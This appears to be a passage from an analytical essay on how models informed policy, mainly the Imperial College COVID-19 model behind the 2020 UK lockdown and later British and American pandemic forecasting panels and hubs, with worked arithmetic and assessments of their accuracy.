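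The repeals have continued. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*, dated 1 October 2026, covers EPA's partial repeal of carbon standards for power plants. Later that month, the administration announced that it would rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production. Zycher (2026), who reported the announcement in *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*, expected lawsuits over that decision too.

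### The British alternative

Britain also used to estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon, but in 2009 the government switched to a value based on its emissions targets. Analysts now estimate the cost per tonne of the most expensive measure needed to meet the target. Suppose the country must cut 100 million tonnes, and can cut 60 million for up to £50 a tonne and the other 40 million for up to £200. The carbon value is then £200 a tonne, and a department should adopt any measure that cuts emissions for less.

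Like the guardrail that Stern and his colleagues recommend, this method needs no damage function. The uncertainty is instead about the future cost of technology, and the value judgement is in the choice of target. Parliament made that judgement openly when it wrote the target into law, so a minister who wants a much lower carbon value has to argue for a weaker target or for cheaper ways of meeting it, whereas an American president could lower the US value with just an executive order. The British value depends on political support for the target, and that support has weakened. In October 2025 the opposition Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which contains the target.

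## The Imperial College model and the UK lockdown, March to June 2020

In March 2020 British ministers had to act on epidemic models within days, whereas Parliament had time to debate Britain's carbon target. The best-known advice came on 16 March from a large modelling group at Imperial College London led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020) estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public responded. A week later the prime minister ordered people to stay at home.

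The group had adapted a model that it built to plan for pandemic influenza and published in 2005 and 2006. It later released the software as CovidSim.

### How the model spreads an infection

The simplest epidemic models divide people into those who can still catch the disease, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered or died. New infections are proportional to the size of the first group times the size of the second. Eubank, Eckstrand and colleagues (2020), in *Commentary on Ferguson, et al.*, explain that such models reproduce the general course of an outbreak but include few of the social details that a policy might change. An individual-based model represents every person separately, so a modeller can simulate closing schools while leaving offices open.

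Ferguson's group used census data to place simulated people in households, then assigned them to schools and to workplaces at realistic commuting distances. At each short time step, the simulation calculates a healthy person's chance of catching the virus at home, at school or work, and in the wider community, where people are more likely to meet if they live close together. It then draws a random number to decide whether the person catches it.

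For example, suppose that living with one infectious person means a 5 percent chance of infection each day (a made-up figure). With two infectious people in the home, the chance is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75 percent

If the computer draws a number between 0 and 1 that is less than 0.0975, the person catches the virus and may pass it on at later steps.

The group set up the model so that about a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third elsewhere. It assumed that symptoms appear after 5.1 days and that an average of 6.5 days pass between a person's infection and the infections they cause. It also assumed that people with symptoms are 50 percent more infectious than people without, that a few individuals infect many others, and that people who recover are immune, at least for a while.

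The model then assigns each infected person a severity of illness, based mainly on age. Overall, 4.4 percent of infected people go to hospital, 30 percent of those need critical care, and half of the critical-care patients die. Critical-care deaths therefore amount to 0.66 percent of all infections (0.044 × 0.30 × 0.50), and deaths among other patients raise the total to 0.9 percent.

Ferguson's group chose these inputs on uneven evidence. It took the age pattern of deaths from Chinese data and checked contact patterns against surveys. It based the share of patients needing critical care on early reports that a professor had passed on privately, and the death rate in critical care on "expert clinical opinion". It doubled contacts in schools because doing so had reproduced the spread of past influenza among children, although nobody yet knew how readily children passed on the new virus.

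### Two numbers behind the headline

Two inputs almost determine the figure of 510,000. The first is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one infectious person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. The group set it at 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan. The second is the infection fatality rate, the share of all infected people, with or without symptoms, who die. The group set it at 0.9 percent.

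A short equation links R0 to the size of an epidemic. Suppose a share z of the population eventually catches the virus, and each of these people has R0 contacts close enough to infect someone. If the contacts fall on people at random, the average person receives R0 × z of them. The chance of receiving none is exp(−R0 × z), where exp means the number 2.718 raised to the power in brackets. The people who receive none are the ones who escape infection, so:

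z = 1 − exp(−R0 × z)

With an R0 of 2.4, trial and error gives a z of about 0.88, because exp(−2.4 × 0.88) is about 0.12. Great Britain had about 66 million people, so:

deaths = 66 million × 0.88 × 0.009 ≈ 520,000

In the simulation only 81 percent of people catch the virus, because their contacts are not random. A sick child exposes the same parents and siblings every day, often after they have already caught the virus. The number of deaths is still close, partly because about 0.95 percent of simulated infections end in death, slightly more than the rounded 0.9 percent.

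Anyone with a calculator could therefore have checked the headline figure on the day it appeared, without the code. The uncertainty in the fatality rate also mattered more than the uncertainty in R0. Ferguson and colleagues gave a range of 0.4 to 1.4 percent for the fatality rate, which in this formula produces about 230,000 to 810,000 deaths. When they varied R0 from 2.0 to 2.6, the simulated total ranged only from 410,000 to 550,000.

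Some epidemiologists thought the model overestimated how many people would be infected. Paul McKeigue of the University of Edinburgh mentioned this criticism in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*. Some people are much more exposed or susceptible than others. The virus reaches them early and then spreads more slowly among the rest, so the epidemic ends sooner than a model with less variation between people would predict. But only a very large correction would remove most of the danger. Even if 44 percent of people caught the virus instead of 88, the formula would still give about 260,000 deaths.

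The figure was for a scenario in which nobody changed their behaviour. Ferguson and colleagues called that scenario unlikely in the sentence that introduced the figure. They also left out any extra deaths from overcrowded hospitals, although peak demand for critical care in their model was more than thirty times the supply.

### Mitigation and suppression

The group compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic and protects the people at greatest risk while immunity builds up in everyone else. Suppression aims to push the reproduction number below 1, so that each case leads to fewer than one new case on average and the epidemic shrinks. The table gives the main results for Great Britain with an R0 of 2.4. The country had about 5,000 critical-care beds available in an emergency.

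| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for critical-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Mitigation: isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households, distancing for people over 70 | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000 | 11,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, distancing for everyone, closed schools and universities | 12,000 | 1,200 |
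| Suppression: all four measures | 8,700 | 1,200 |

In the mitigation run, most measures last three months. In the suppression runs, which cover two years, the government starts distancing and any closures when hospitals find 60 new critical-care cases in a week, and pauses them when the number falls to 15. With all four measures, distancing is in force 78 percent of the time. If the government waits for 400 cases a week instead of 60, deaths rise from 8,700 to 39,000.

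These results depend on what the group assumed people would do. It assumed, for example, that distancing would cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75 percent, and that half of households would obey a quarantine. *The coronavirus response*, a critique of the group's work, examines such assumptions and the dramatic contrast in graphs that show an epidemic with and without a measure. Ferguson and colleagues described their assumptions as mostly pessimistic and warned that no country had tried anything so disruptive for so long. The 75 percent figure was a reasonable guess, but the group could not use the model to test it.

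Eubank and colleagues doubted that a government could switch restrictions on and off as the suppression scenarios required. Cases keep rising for a while after people stop meeting, and few officials would lift restrictions knowing that many people would then be infected. But they found the Imperial model's bleak results consistent with those of other models that made similar assumptions, and expected a simple three-group model to lead to much the same general conclusions.

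### The change of policy

On 12 March the government asked people with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for seven days. On 16 March it asked whole households to isolate if one member fell ill, and everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. Schools closed to most pupils after 20 March, and the government ordered a lockdown on 23 March.

Many accounts give Imperial most of the credit or blame for the lockdown. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, wrote in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* that the model was one of the key drivers of the decision. Horner and Symons (2020), in *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, considered the model's results decisive, though they relied on press reports and the government's visible actions.

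Ministers and their advisers had evidence besides Report 9. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government in a crisis, considered the report on 16 March. It was one of four papers behind a joint statement by the government's expert modelling group, according to the government's page for the paper, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020). Two weeks earlier, Imperial College London (2020) had estimated the effects of similar measures in a "reasonable worst case". SAGE also considered *Adoption and impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19, 3 March 2020* (2020), on which the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had worked with Imperial. The London school also had its own model of the British epidemic, which Davies, Kucharski and colleagues (2020) later described in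 *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand*. Thompson (2020) confirms in *Epidemiological models are important tools for guiding COVID-19 interventions* that the expert group saw the model's results. Ministers and advisers could also see the crowded hospitals in Italy and the lockdowns across Europe.

Matt Keeling, a member of the expert group, told the Science Media Centre that it was a "myth" that Imperial's model alone had caused the lockdown. He had reason to defend the group's work, but the official papers support him. The model influenced the decision but was not its only cause, and the papers don't show what ministers would have done without it.

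Ferguson and colleagues explained the change in advice by saying they had concluded only "in the last few days" that mitigation would overwhelm the hospitals. Doctors in Italy and Britain had reported that patients needed about twice as much critical care as planners had assumed, and the National Health Service had become surer of how many beds it could add. Ferguson and colleagues did not cite the estimate of total deaths as a reason. But even under the earlier assumption, demand would have been about four times capacity instead of eight, so the new figures worsened an existing problem.

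Report 9 also recommended a policy, which a budget office would not do. It stated that it did not consider the ethical or economic implications of either strategy, but concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". That conclusion requires a judgement that overwhelmed hospitals would be worse than months of closed schools and businesses. Most people probably shared that judgement in March 2020, but the model did not include lost schooling or lost jobs, so it could not weigh them against the deaths. Horner and Symons point out that epidemiologists cannot decide how much to value children's education against the health of the elderly. Ministers were free to reject the advice, but doing little would have been very hard to defend after Imperial published the figure of 510,000 deaths.

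### The dispute over the code

In March, outsiders could check the arithmetic but not the simulation. Ferguson said on Twitter that he had written the program more than 13 years earlier, as "thousands of lines of undocumented C", a programming language. *Better software, better COVID-19 research* (2020), from Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, quotes the message and reports that Microsoft and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, were helping to rework the program. The group released a cleaned-up version in late April, about six weeks after Report 9. This was much faster than the release of the equations behind *The Limits to Growth*, which took two and a half years, but the lockdown had already been in place for a month.

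Programmers criticised the code at once. Wooldridge lists their main complaints:

- The code had few comments to explain what each part did.
- The original program was reportedly a single file of about 15,000 lines.
- Some assumptions were buried in the code, where an epidemiologist would struggle to find them.
- The released code was not the version that had produced Report 9, and no independent experts had reviewed the paper before it came out.
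- The program could give different results when someone ran it twice with the same settings.

The last complaint was the most serious. A model that uses random numbers normally produces a slightly different epidemic on each run. Programmers make a run repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates all the others. If the result still changes, they can't easily tell harmless variation from a mistake. Averaging many runs reduces the effect of chance, but Report 9 used only one run for each result.

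Opponents of the lockdown took up these criticisms. One newspaper called the code "a buggy mess", and the Conservative member of Parliament David Davis questioned the "secret and potentially flawed calculations". Ferguson replied that his group had no time to polish the software. He later estimated that locking down a week earlier could have saved 20,000 lives, which would mean that each day of delay led to many more deaths. That urgency justifies publishing the results before tidying the code, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the code private after publication, because outsiders could have started looking for errors in March.

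Horner and Symons wanted CovidSim held to a much higher standard. They compared its public version with the rules engineers follow for software in cars and aircraft, where a fault can kill people, and found that it fell short. They chose not to assess the epidemiology. Nobody could have met those standards within a few days of a new outbreak, so governments should follow Wooldridge's advice to pay for a well-built national model and test it openly before the next pandemic.

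### The independent rerun

Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, ran the released code for CODECHECK, a project he had co-founded to test the programs behind scientific papers. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May. His output files were identical to those from Ferguson's run of the new code. Most of his numbers differed from those in Report 9 by less than 5 percent.

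Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons for the differences: the new code produces the same result every time for a fixed seed and a fixed number of parallel processes, it uses slightly different population files, and Eglen's results are averages of ten runs. The same page quotes John Carmack, a video-game programmer who had helped clean up the code. He said that bugs had turned up, but mostly in unused parts of the program.

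A difference of 5 percent would move 510,000 deaths by about 25,000, which would not have changed anyone's view of the policy. The British Computer Society found "no credible evidence" of major problems with the code, according to Times Higher Education, though it worried about how academics write and review software. A later team obtained the original, unreleased program and reproduced the published results exactly on a cloud service, but not on an ordinary Linux machine. The worst accusation, that the numbers resulted from bad programming, was therefore wrong.

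Reproducing the group's results did not show that they were right. If the group had typed in a fatality rate of 9 percent instead of 0.9, anyone rerunning the code with that input would have reproduced a forecast of about 5 million deaths. Eglen repeated the group's calculation with the group's inputs and used two of Ferguson's own scripts to summarise the output, so his test could reveal a faulty or invented result but not a false assumption. The University of Cambridge stated that he had not reviewed the epidemiology, and Chawla (2020) made the same point in *Critiqued Coronavirus Simulation Gets Thumbs up from Code-Checking Efforts*, a news story in *Nature*.

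### A faster epidemic than the group assumed

Physicists and other scientists at the University of Edinburgh went further by changing the inputs. One of them, Graeme Ackland, wrote in The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) that volunteers had taken on replicating influential work because even the best groups can make mistakes when policymakers want quick answers. That October, the Edinburgh team reported in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019* (2020) that CovidSim would have forecast the later data well with an R0 of about 3.5.

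This was outside the range of 2.0 to 2.6 that Ferguson's group had tested. Critics of the group had complained that the range was too narrow and that Wuhan was a poor guide to Britain, and on this point they were right. But the error ran against those who thought the model too alarming. If each infection leads to the next after 6.5 days, four rounds take 26 days:

2.4 × 2.4 × 2.4 × 2.4 ≈ 33 cases from each early case

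3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5 × 3.5 ≈ 150 cases from each early case

With an R0 of 3.5 instead of 2.4, the epidemic would be about four and a half times as large after less than a month, and ministers would have had less time than they thought. The eventual death toll would change little, since the simple formula gives about 570,000 deaths with no response at 3.5, compared with 520,000 at 2.4. The good fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast, because the Edinburgh team could compare different values of R0 with deaths that had already happened.

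Newspapers paid more attention to another of the team's findings, that closing schools could increase the total number of deaths. Ackland at first suspected a mistake, but the result was already visible in Report 9. In one set of runs in that report, the best mitigation policy cut deaths by 49 percent, to roughly 260,000. With schools and universities closed as well, the reduction was only 29 percent, to roughly 360,000. In these runs the restrictions end after a few months. Closing schools leaves more young people without immunity, so the second wave is larger and reaches older people who are no longer keeping their distance.

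People drew opposite conclusions from this finding. Imperial College London's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* presented the study as proof that Imperial's modelling was sound. McKeigue thought the finding fitted the case for protecting the vulnerable and letting others live more normally. Keeling objected that the result depended on lifting every restriction after three months and then letting a second wave run unchecked, which no government planned to do. Mark Woolhouse, another Edinburgh epidemiologist, also said the scenario was probably unrealistic, but thought it showed that a lockdown only buys time.

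The value of that time depended on a vaccine. The Edinburgh team found that without one, no mitigation strategy would keep deaths below 200,000. Neither model could have predicted how soon a vaccine would arrive. Ferguson and colleagues had expected a wait of at least 12 to 18 months, but Britain began vaccinating in December 2020, less than nine months after Report 9. Vaccines could therefore prevent many of the infections that the lockdown had postponed, or make them milder.

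### Testing 940 inputs

Researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań measured how uncertain CovidSim's results were and published their findings in February 2021. They counted 940 inputs, but many, such as settings for vaccines that did not exist, had no effect on the COVID-19 runs. With advice from Imperial, the researchers varied 60 inputs and kept the 19 that affected the results most. They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two suppression scenarios, drawing different values for these inputs each time.

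In the first scenario, with an R0 of 2.4 and early action, Report 9 had given 8,700 deaths. The average of the new runs was almost twice as high, and a few runs gave five or six times as many deaths. The researchers compared the typical spread of the inputs with the spread of the results:

0.61 ÷ 0.195 ≈ 3.1

The inputs typically varied by about 20 percent around their averages and the number of deaths by about 61 percent, so the model tripled the uncertainty. It doubled the uncertainty in the second scenario, which had an R0 of 2.6 and later action.

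Three inputs caused about half of the variation in the first scenario and two-thirds in the second: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effect of distancing on people's contacts, and the delay before people with symptoms isolated. The last two describe how people respond to a policy, which epidemiologists could hardly know before anyone had tried it.

Even this wider range did not match events well. By the end of June 2020, the United Kingdom had recorded about 40,000 deaths, far more than Report 9 gave for two years of early and strict suppression. The simulated epidemics started too slowly, which fits the Edinburgh team's finding about R0. The researchers acknowledged that Ferguson's group had never claimed to predict the death count of the following months, but they argued that a single figure is misleading. A minister who saw only Report 9's version of the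 second scenario might expect 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but other runs with the same measures reached that number in under 200 days.

The threefold uncertainty applies to the suppression runs, not to the estimate of 510,000 deaths, which follows almost directly from two inputs. The warning about doing nothing was therefore more reliable than the comparison of measures, which ministers needed to decide which restrictions to impose and for how long.

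### Whether the lockdown turned the epidemic

Some critics pointed to Sweden, which never imposed a full lockdown and had far fewer deaths than they believed the model implied. By the end of May, Sweden had recorded about 4.2 deaths per 10,000 people, compared with about 7 in England. But Swedes stayed at home more and met fewer people without being ordered to, so Sweden does not show what happens when people don't change their behaviour. Its experience suggests that voluntary caution can achieve a good deal of what Report 9 credited to government measures.

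After the first wave, researchers at Imperial and at a Medical Research Council unit in Cambridge fitted new models to records of deaths and concluded that the UK lockdown had been essential to ending it. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) criticises their methods. One of the Imperial models assumed that each measure had the same proportional effect in every European country, but it gave the effect of a full lockdown more freedom to vary. The paper also argues that the Cambridge model showed infections rising until the lockdown because the researchers had built that pattern into it. If infections began to fall some days before the lockdown, the milder advice of 16 March and people's own fear had already helped to reduce them.

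That would mean the lockdown itself saved fewer lives, but ministers could not have known it on 23 March. Report 9 estimated that a change in infections takes two to three weeks to appear in hospital figures, so most patients arriving that day had caught the virus before the government advised anyone to stay at home.

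## Pandemic modelling by panels and groups of models, 2020 to 2025

One team produced Report 9. The British government also had a panel that compared results from several teams, the operational subgroup of the Scientific Pandemic Infections Group on Modelling (SPI-M-O). *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) reports that the panel first discussed COVID-19 on 27 January 2020, then met at least weekly and grew to around 50 modellers. The panel sent its findings to SAGE, which considered them alongside evidence from virologists, doctors and behavioural scientists.

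### How the British panel reached a consensus

One of the panel's regular tasks was to estimate R, the reproduction number at a given moment, which is above 1 when the epidemic is growing. *Combining models to generate a consensus effective reproduction number R* describes the weekly routine as the UK Health Security Agency later ran it:

1. Each modelling team sends in its estimates.
2. Agency staff combine them into one.
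3. The modellers meet officials, explain their results and question one another's.
4. They may drop a model for that week, but only if it contains a clear error or behaves in a way that epidemiology cannot justify.
5. They recommend a consensus estimate to a review group, which approves and publishes it.

The second step involves a choice about how much each team should count. Suppose three teams estimate R at 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2. The first gives a standard error of 0.02, and the other two give 0.1. A common statistical method weights each estimate by 1 ÷ (standard error)², so the first team gets a weight of 2,500 and the others 100 each:

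weighted average = (2,500 × 0.9 + 100 × 1.1 + 100 × 1.2) ÷ 2,700 ≈ 0.92

equal average = (0.9 + 1.1 + 1.2) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.07

The epidemic is shrinking by the first method and growing by the second. In 2022, Tom Maishman and colleagues described the statistics behind the British estimates. They favoured equal weights, since a team may report a small error only because it has overlooked some of the uncertainty.

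For broader questions, such as what might happen after schools reopened, the panel produced a consensus statement. Graham Medley, an epidemiologist who co-chaired the panel, describes the process in *A consensus of evidence* (Medley, 2022). Officials sent questions, and members could add issues of their own. Members supplied the science, but civil servants did most of the writing, for other civil servants. Members often challenged one another's assumptions with the phrase "tell me why I'm wrong". Medley thinks this protected the advice from any one person's preferences and individual modellers from pressure.

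The panel produced three kinds of results. Short-term forecasts covered about two weeks, during which most hospital admissions would come from people already infected. From September 2020, medium-term projections covered three to six weeks and assumed that transmission would continue at its current rate. Scenarios made explicit assumptions about policy, vaccines or new variants.

### What was lost on the way to ministers

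*Science and policy in extremis* notes that the panel published its consensus statements but not its minutes. Outsiders could read the agreed range without learning which teams had disagreed or why. SAGE then condensed these statements, with evidence from other fields, into its own minutes.

Medley considers the text of the statements more important than the graphs, but the graphs got more attention. On 31 October 2020, when the prime minister, Boris Johnson, announced a second lockdown for England, the government showed a chart of four scenarios for daily deaths, the highest of which reached 4,000. The scenarios were several weeks old, and critics pointed out that the highest one implied about 1,000 deaths a day by then, several times the actual number. A member of the House of Lords asked why the government had shown the chart, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 9th November 2020*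 (2020). The health minister Lord Bethell replied that the statistics regulator had objected to the material used in press conferences, not to the statistics. This was a poor defence, since most of the public saw only the press conference.

Ministers also had trouble with the modelling. After a meeting about schools in May 2020, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his diary that models would not provide the answer and that Johnson was "clearly bamboozled".

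For most of 2020, the government also did not tell the panel what it was trying to achieve. The modellers needed to know because they had to assume some future policy, which would change the epidemic. John Edmunds, a panel member from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the official inquiry that the panel had been slow to model lockdowns in detail because he was unsure whether such radical measures were politically acceptable (quoted in Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). The modellers' belief that ministers might reject a lockdown may therefore be part of the reason ministers received little detailed advice on one.

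### The American Forecast Hub

In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. The hub combined forecasts by a fixed formula, whereas the British panel reached agreement by discussion. Any team could take part without revealing its code or data, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. By May 2022 the hub had collected more than 92 million predictions from 110 models.

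Each week, teams forecast deaths one to four weeks ahead, and could go up to twenty. A full forecast consisted of 23 numbers called quantiles, which showed how likely the team considered different outcomes. If the 95 percent quantile for California was 1,200, the team saw a 5 percent chance of more than 1,200 deaths there.

The hub combined the forecasts into an ensemble, at first by averaging each quantile across the teams. In July 2020 it switched to the median, which reduces the effect of extreme forecasts. If five teams predict 900, 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 6,000 deaths, the average is 2,010 but the median is 1,050. CDC used the ensemble in its public statements.

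Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, compared 28 models over 79 weeks. Their scoring method penalises both vagueness and false confidence. For a range that a team expects to contain the result 95 percent of the time:

score = width of the range + 40 × distance by which the result falls outside it

Suppose 1,200 people die. A team that predicted 900 to 1,100 scores 4,200, which is 200 for the width of its range plus 40 for each of the 100 deaths by which the range fell short. A team that predicted 700 to 1,500 scores 800, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors. A prediction of 0 to 10,000 would contain the true number but score 10,000. The full score combines such results for ranges of different widths with the error of the central forecast.

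The hub's baseline model used the previous week's number of deaths as its central forecast. The ensemble's error was 39 percent smaller than the baseline's. Of the other 26 models, 17 also beat the baseline and nine did not.

The best single model was almost as good as the ensemble, with an error 37 percent below the baseline's. But nobody could have known in advance which model that would be, and the rankings changed from week to week and state to state. The ensemble ranked first less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. A health department that has to pick one forecast in advance should prefer the ensemble for that reliability.

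Forecasts were much less accurate further ahead, with errors about 76 percent larger at four weeks than at one week. Only two teams forecast twenty weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at twenty weeks were 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. The models also tended to predict too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In some of the steepest waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95 percent ranges contained the actual number less than 80 percent of the time. Combining models did not help much in these waves, when hospitals most needed a warning, because most of the models had missed the same change in trend.

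### The early IHME forecasts

The evaluation starts in late April 2020, so it leaves out the weeks when a model from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington dominated American news. IHME published its first national forecast on 26 March, and White House officials soon began citing it. The researchers fitted a curve to the deaths recorded so far, using the course of the epidemic in Wuhan and other places as a guide, instead of simulating how people infect one another. The curve was symmetrical, so deaths in the forecast fell about as fast as they had risen.

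| Date of forecast | US deaths forecast by 4 August 2020 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | 81,000 | 38,000 to 162,000 |
| 8 April | 60,000 | 31,000 to 127,000 |
| 4 May | 134,000 | 95,000 to 243,000 |

The country passed 60,000 deaths at the end of April, three months earlier than forecast, and more than 150,000 people had died by 4 August. The first range had included that outcome, but the April revision, made with more data, excluded it. Roman Marchant and colleagues compared the earliest next-day forecasts with actual deaths and found that, on some days, the number of deaths fell outside the 95 percent range in about 70 percent of states, instead of the expected 5 percent or so.

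IHME attributed much of the increase in May to states lifting restrictions and people moving around more. This explains part of the later toll but not the failure in April, because people infected after the restrictions ended could not have died by then. In May the institute also added a simulation of transmission to its model. Frequent revision was reasonable when the data changed daily. The damage came from the narrow ranges and from officials treating the latest central figure as settled.

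The later IHME model did better. In the comparison by Cramer and colleagues, its error was 21 percent lower than the baseline's, but its 95 percent ranges still contained the actual result only 59 percent of the time.

### Forecasts that change the result

A weather forecast has no effect on the rain, but an epidemic forecast may persuade people to stay at home. Suppose 1,000 people will die next month if nobody hears a forecast, and that every two deaths in a published forecast frighten people into preventing one:

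actual deaths = 1,000 − (0.5 × forecast deaths)

Suppose 1,000 people would die if no forecast were published, and a published forecast prevents half as many deaths as it predicts because people take precautions. If a modeller publishes 1,000, only 500 people die, and the forecast looks wrong although it saved 500 lives. A modeller who understood the public's reaction could publish 667, which would prevent about 333 deaths and leave 667. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions, provided people's reaction changes smoothly with the forecast.

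Government decisions often change more abruptly. If ministers impose a lockdown whenever the public forecast exceeds 800 deaths, and the lockdown cuts deaths from 1,000 to 300, no public forecast can be accurate. Any forecast above 800 leads to 300 deaths, and any forecast of 800 or fewer leads to 1,000.

Modellers can therefore say that a frightening forecast proved wrong because people changed their behaviour in response to it. This is sometimes true, but it is also a convenient excuse for a bad model. The claim needs separate evidence, such as surveys or mobile-phone data showing that people went out less after the forecast appeared, and that the change was large enough to explain the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

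### The Omicron scenarios of December 2021

The Omicron variant, which South African scientists reported in late November 2021, spread very fast through Britain. On 8 December the government announced "Plan B" for England, which included working from home, more mask-wearing and COVID passes for large events. Ministers then had to decide whether to tighten restrictions further, either before or after Christmas.

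In mid-December SPI-M-O gave SAGE scenarios for England in which the government took no measures beyond Plan B and deaths peaked at between 600 and 6,000 a day. Newspapers put the higher figure in their headlines. The modellers varied how far Omicron could evade immunity and how well boosters worked, but in most runs they assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, the variant it was replacing.

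The cabinet met on 20 December and imposed no further restrictions on England, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland tightened theirs after Christmas. SAGE considered SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 22 December 2021* (2021) on 23 December. By then, the first British studies were indicating that Omicron caused milder illness. Deaths in England peaked in January at fewer than 300 a day, less than half the lowest figure in the modelled range.

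Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*, had challenged Medley on Twitter two days before the cabinet meeting. JPMorgan analysts had adjusted the London School's model for a milder variant and found that hospitals could cope without new restrictions. Nelson asked why the official modellers had not shown such a case. Medley answered that they generally modelled what officials asked them to, and questioned what decision makers would learn from a scenario that required no action. Nelson concluded that officials were seeing only bad outcomes that would justify restrictions.

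Medley had a point, because modellers have time for only a few scenarios and ministers prepare mainly for the bad ones. But the cabinet was deciding whether to act at all, so a plausible case in which restrictions were unnecessary mattered as much as one in which they were essential. Early reports from South Africa had suggested milder illness. That may have been because its population was younger and many people had already had the virus, but the uncertainty was a reason to model different levels of severity.

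In his 2022 article, Medley responds to critics, some of whom said that officials controlled the evidence and others that modellers shaped it to get the policies they wanted. He calls the two charges mutually exclusive and both inaccurate. They are compatible, however, since officials can choose the questions while modellers choose the assumptions. The resulting set of scenarios can be one-sided even if both groups act in good faith.

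### Why a wrong number does not refute a scenario

The scenarios described what would happen if Omicron was as severe as Delta and people carried on much as before. Omicron turned out to be milder, and many people cancelled their plans before Christmas, so the low death toll alone did not prove the modelling wrong.

A rough adjustment shows how much severity mattered. Tommy Nyberg and colleagues later estimated in *The Lancet* that an English person infected with Omicron had about 0.31 times the risk of death of someone infected with Delta:

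600 × 0.31 ≈ 190 deaths a day

6,000 × 0.31 ≈ 1,900 deaths a day

The actual peak falls near the bottom of this adjusted range. The transmission models may still have been too pessimistic, but the severity assumption explains much of the gap. Whether that assumption was reasonable in mid-December is a separate question, and both the modellers and the officials who commissioned them should be accountable for it.

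A correct projection can be just as misleading. *Modeling COVID-19 scenarios for the United States* (Reiner, Barber and colleagues, 2020), published in October 2020, gave IHME's projection of about 511,000 American deaths by the end of February 2021. The actual total was about 513,000. But the scenario assumed that states would bring back distancing orders when daily deaths passed 8 per million people, and states such as South Dakota far exceeded that level without doing so. The close match therefore came partly from errors that cancelled out.

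### How the US Scenario Modeling Hub scored scenarios

If a scenario can't be judged wrong when its conditions aren't met, modellers could protect any result by choosing conditions that never occur. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which began work in December 2020, tried to prevent this. In each round, its organisers asked public health officials which uncertainties mattered, then usually chose a high and a low value for two of them. Combining these values gave four scenarios, for example with fast or slow vaccination and a more or less transmissible variant. Between four and nine teams modelled all four.

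Unlike the Forecast Hub, this hub averaged the teams' probabilities. If one team expects 0 to 100 deaths and another expects 900 to 1,000, this method gives half the weight to each range, so the combined result still shows the disagreement. Averaging the ends of the ranges would give 450 to 550, which neither team expects.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assessed the hub's work in two stages. The first was to check whether the scenarios' assumptions bracketed what actually happened. For example, assumed vaccination rates of 70 and 80 percent would bracket an actual rate of 75 percent. The scenarios bracketed the actual value for 14 of the 19 assumptions that the researchers could test. The researchers lacked the data to test assumptions about distancing and similar measures, which often matter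 most to a politician.

They then scored the projections only for the scenarios closest to what happened, and only until an unexpected variant became dominant. On average, such a variant arrived 22 weeks into the projection. 31 percent of the scenario-weeks met both conditions. In these, the ensemble's 95 percent ranges contained the actual outcome about 79 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for a typical single model. The ensemble's errors were 39 to 58 percent smaller than those of a model that assumed no change. But it correctly identified only 24 percent of the periods in which cases, hospital admissions or deaths were rising.

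The second stage is useful because it distinguishes a bad assumption from a bad model. For the Delta wave in 2021, the variant's transmissibility fell within the range the scenarios covered, yet the ensemble badly missed the size and timing of the wave. The assumption about transmissibility therefore doesn't explain the error, although protection from vaccines also faded faster than the modellers expected. For Omicron, the hub varied both severity and transmissibility, and its projections of cases and hospital admissions were more accurate than even the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts. Comparing the hub with the British modellers is not entirely fair, because it had more South African data than they had in mid-December, but the comparison supports Nelson's complaint about severity.

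The researchers decided after the event which scenarios had been closest to reality, so their judgement may have favoured the models. Even so, those scenarios gave the most accurate results in only 57 percent of comparisons. In the rest, the ensemble sometimes did well under the wrong assumptions.

### The Covid Inquiry and the missing economics

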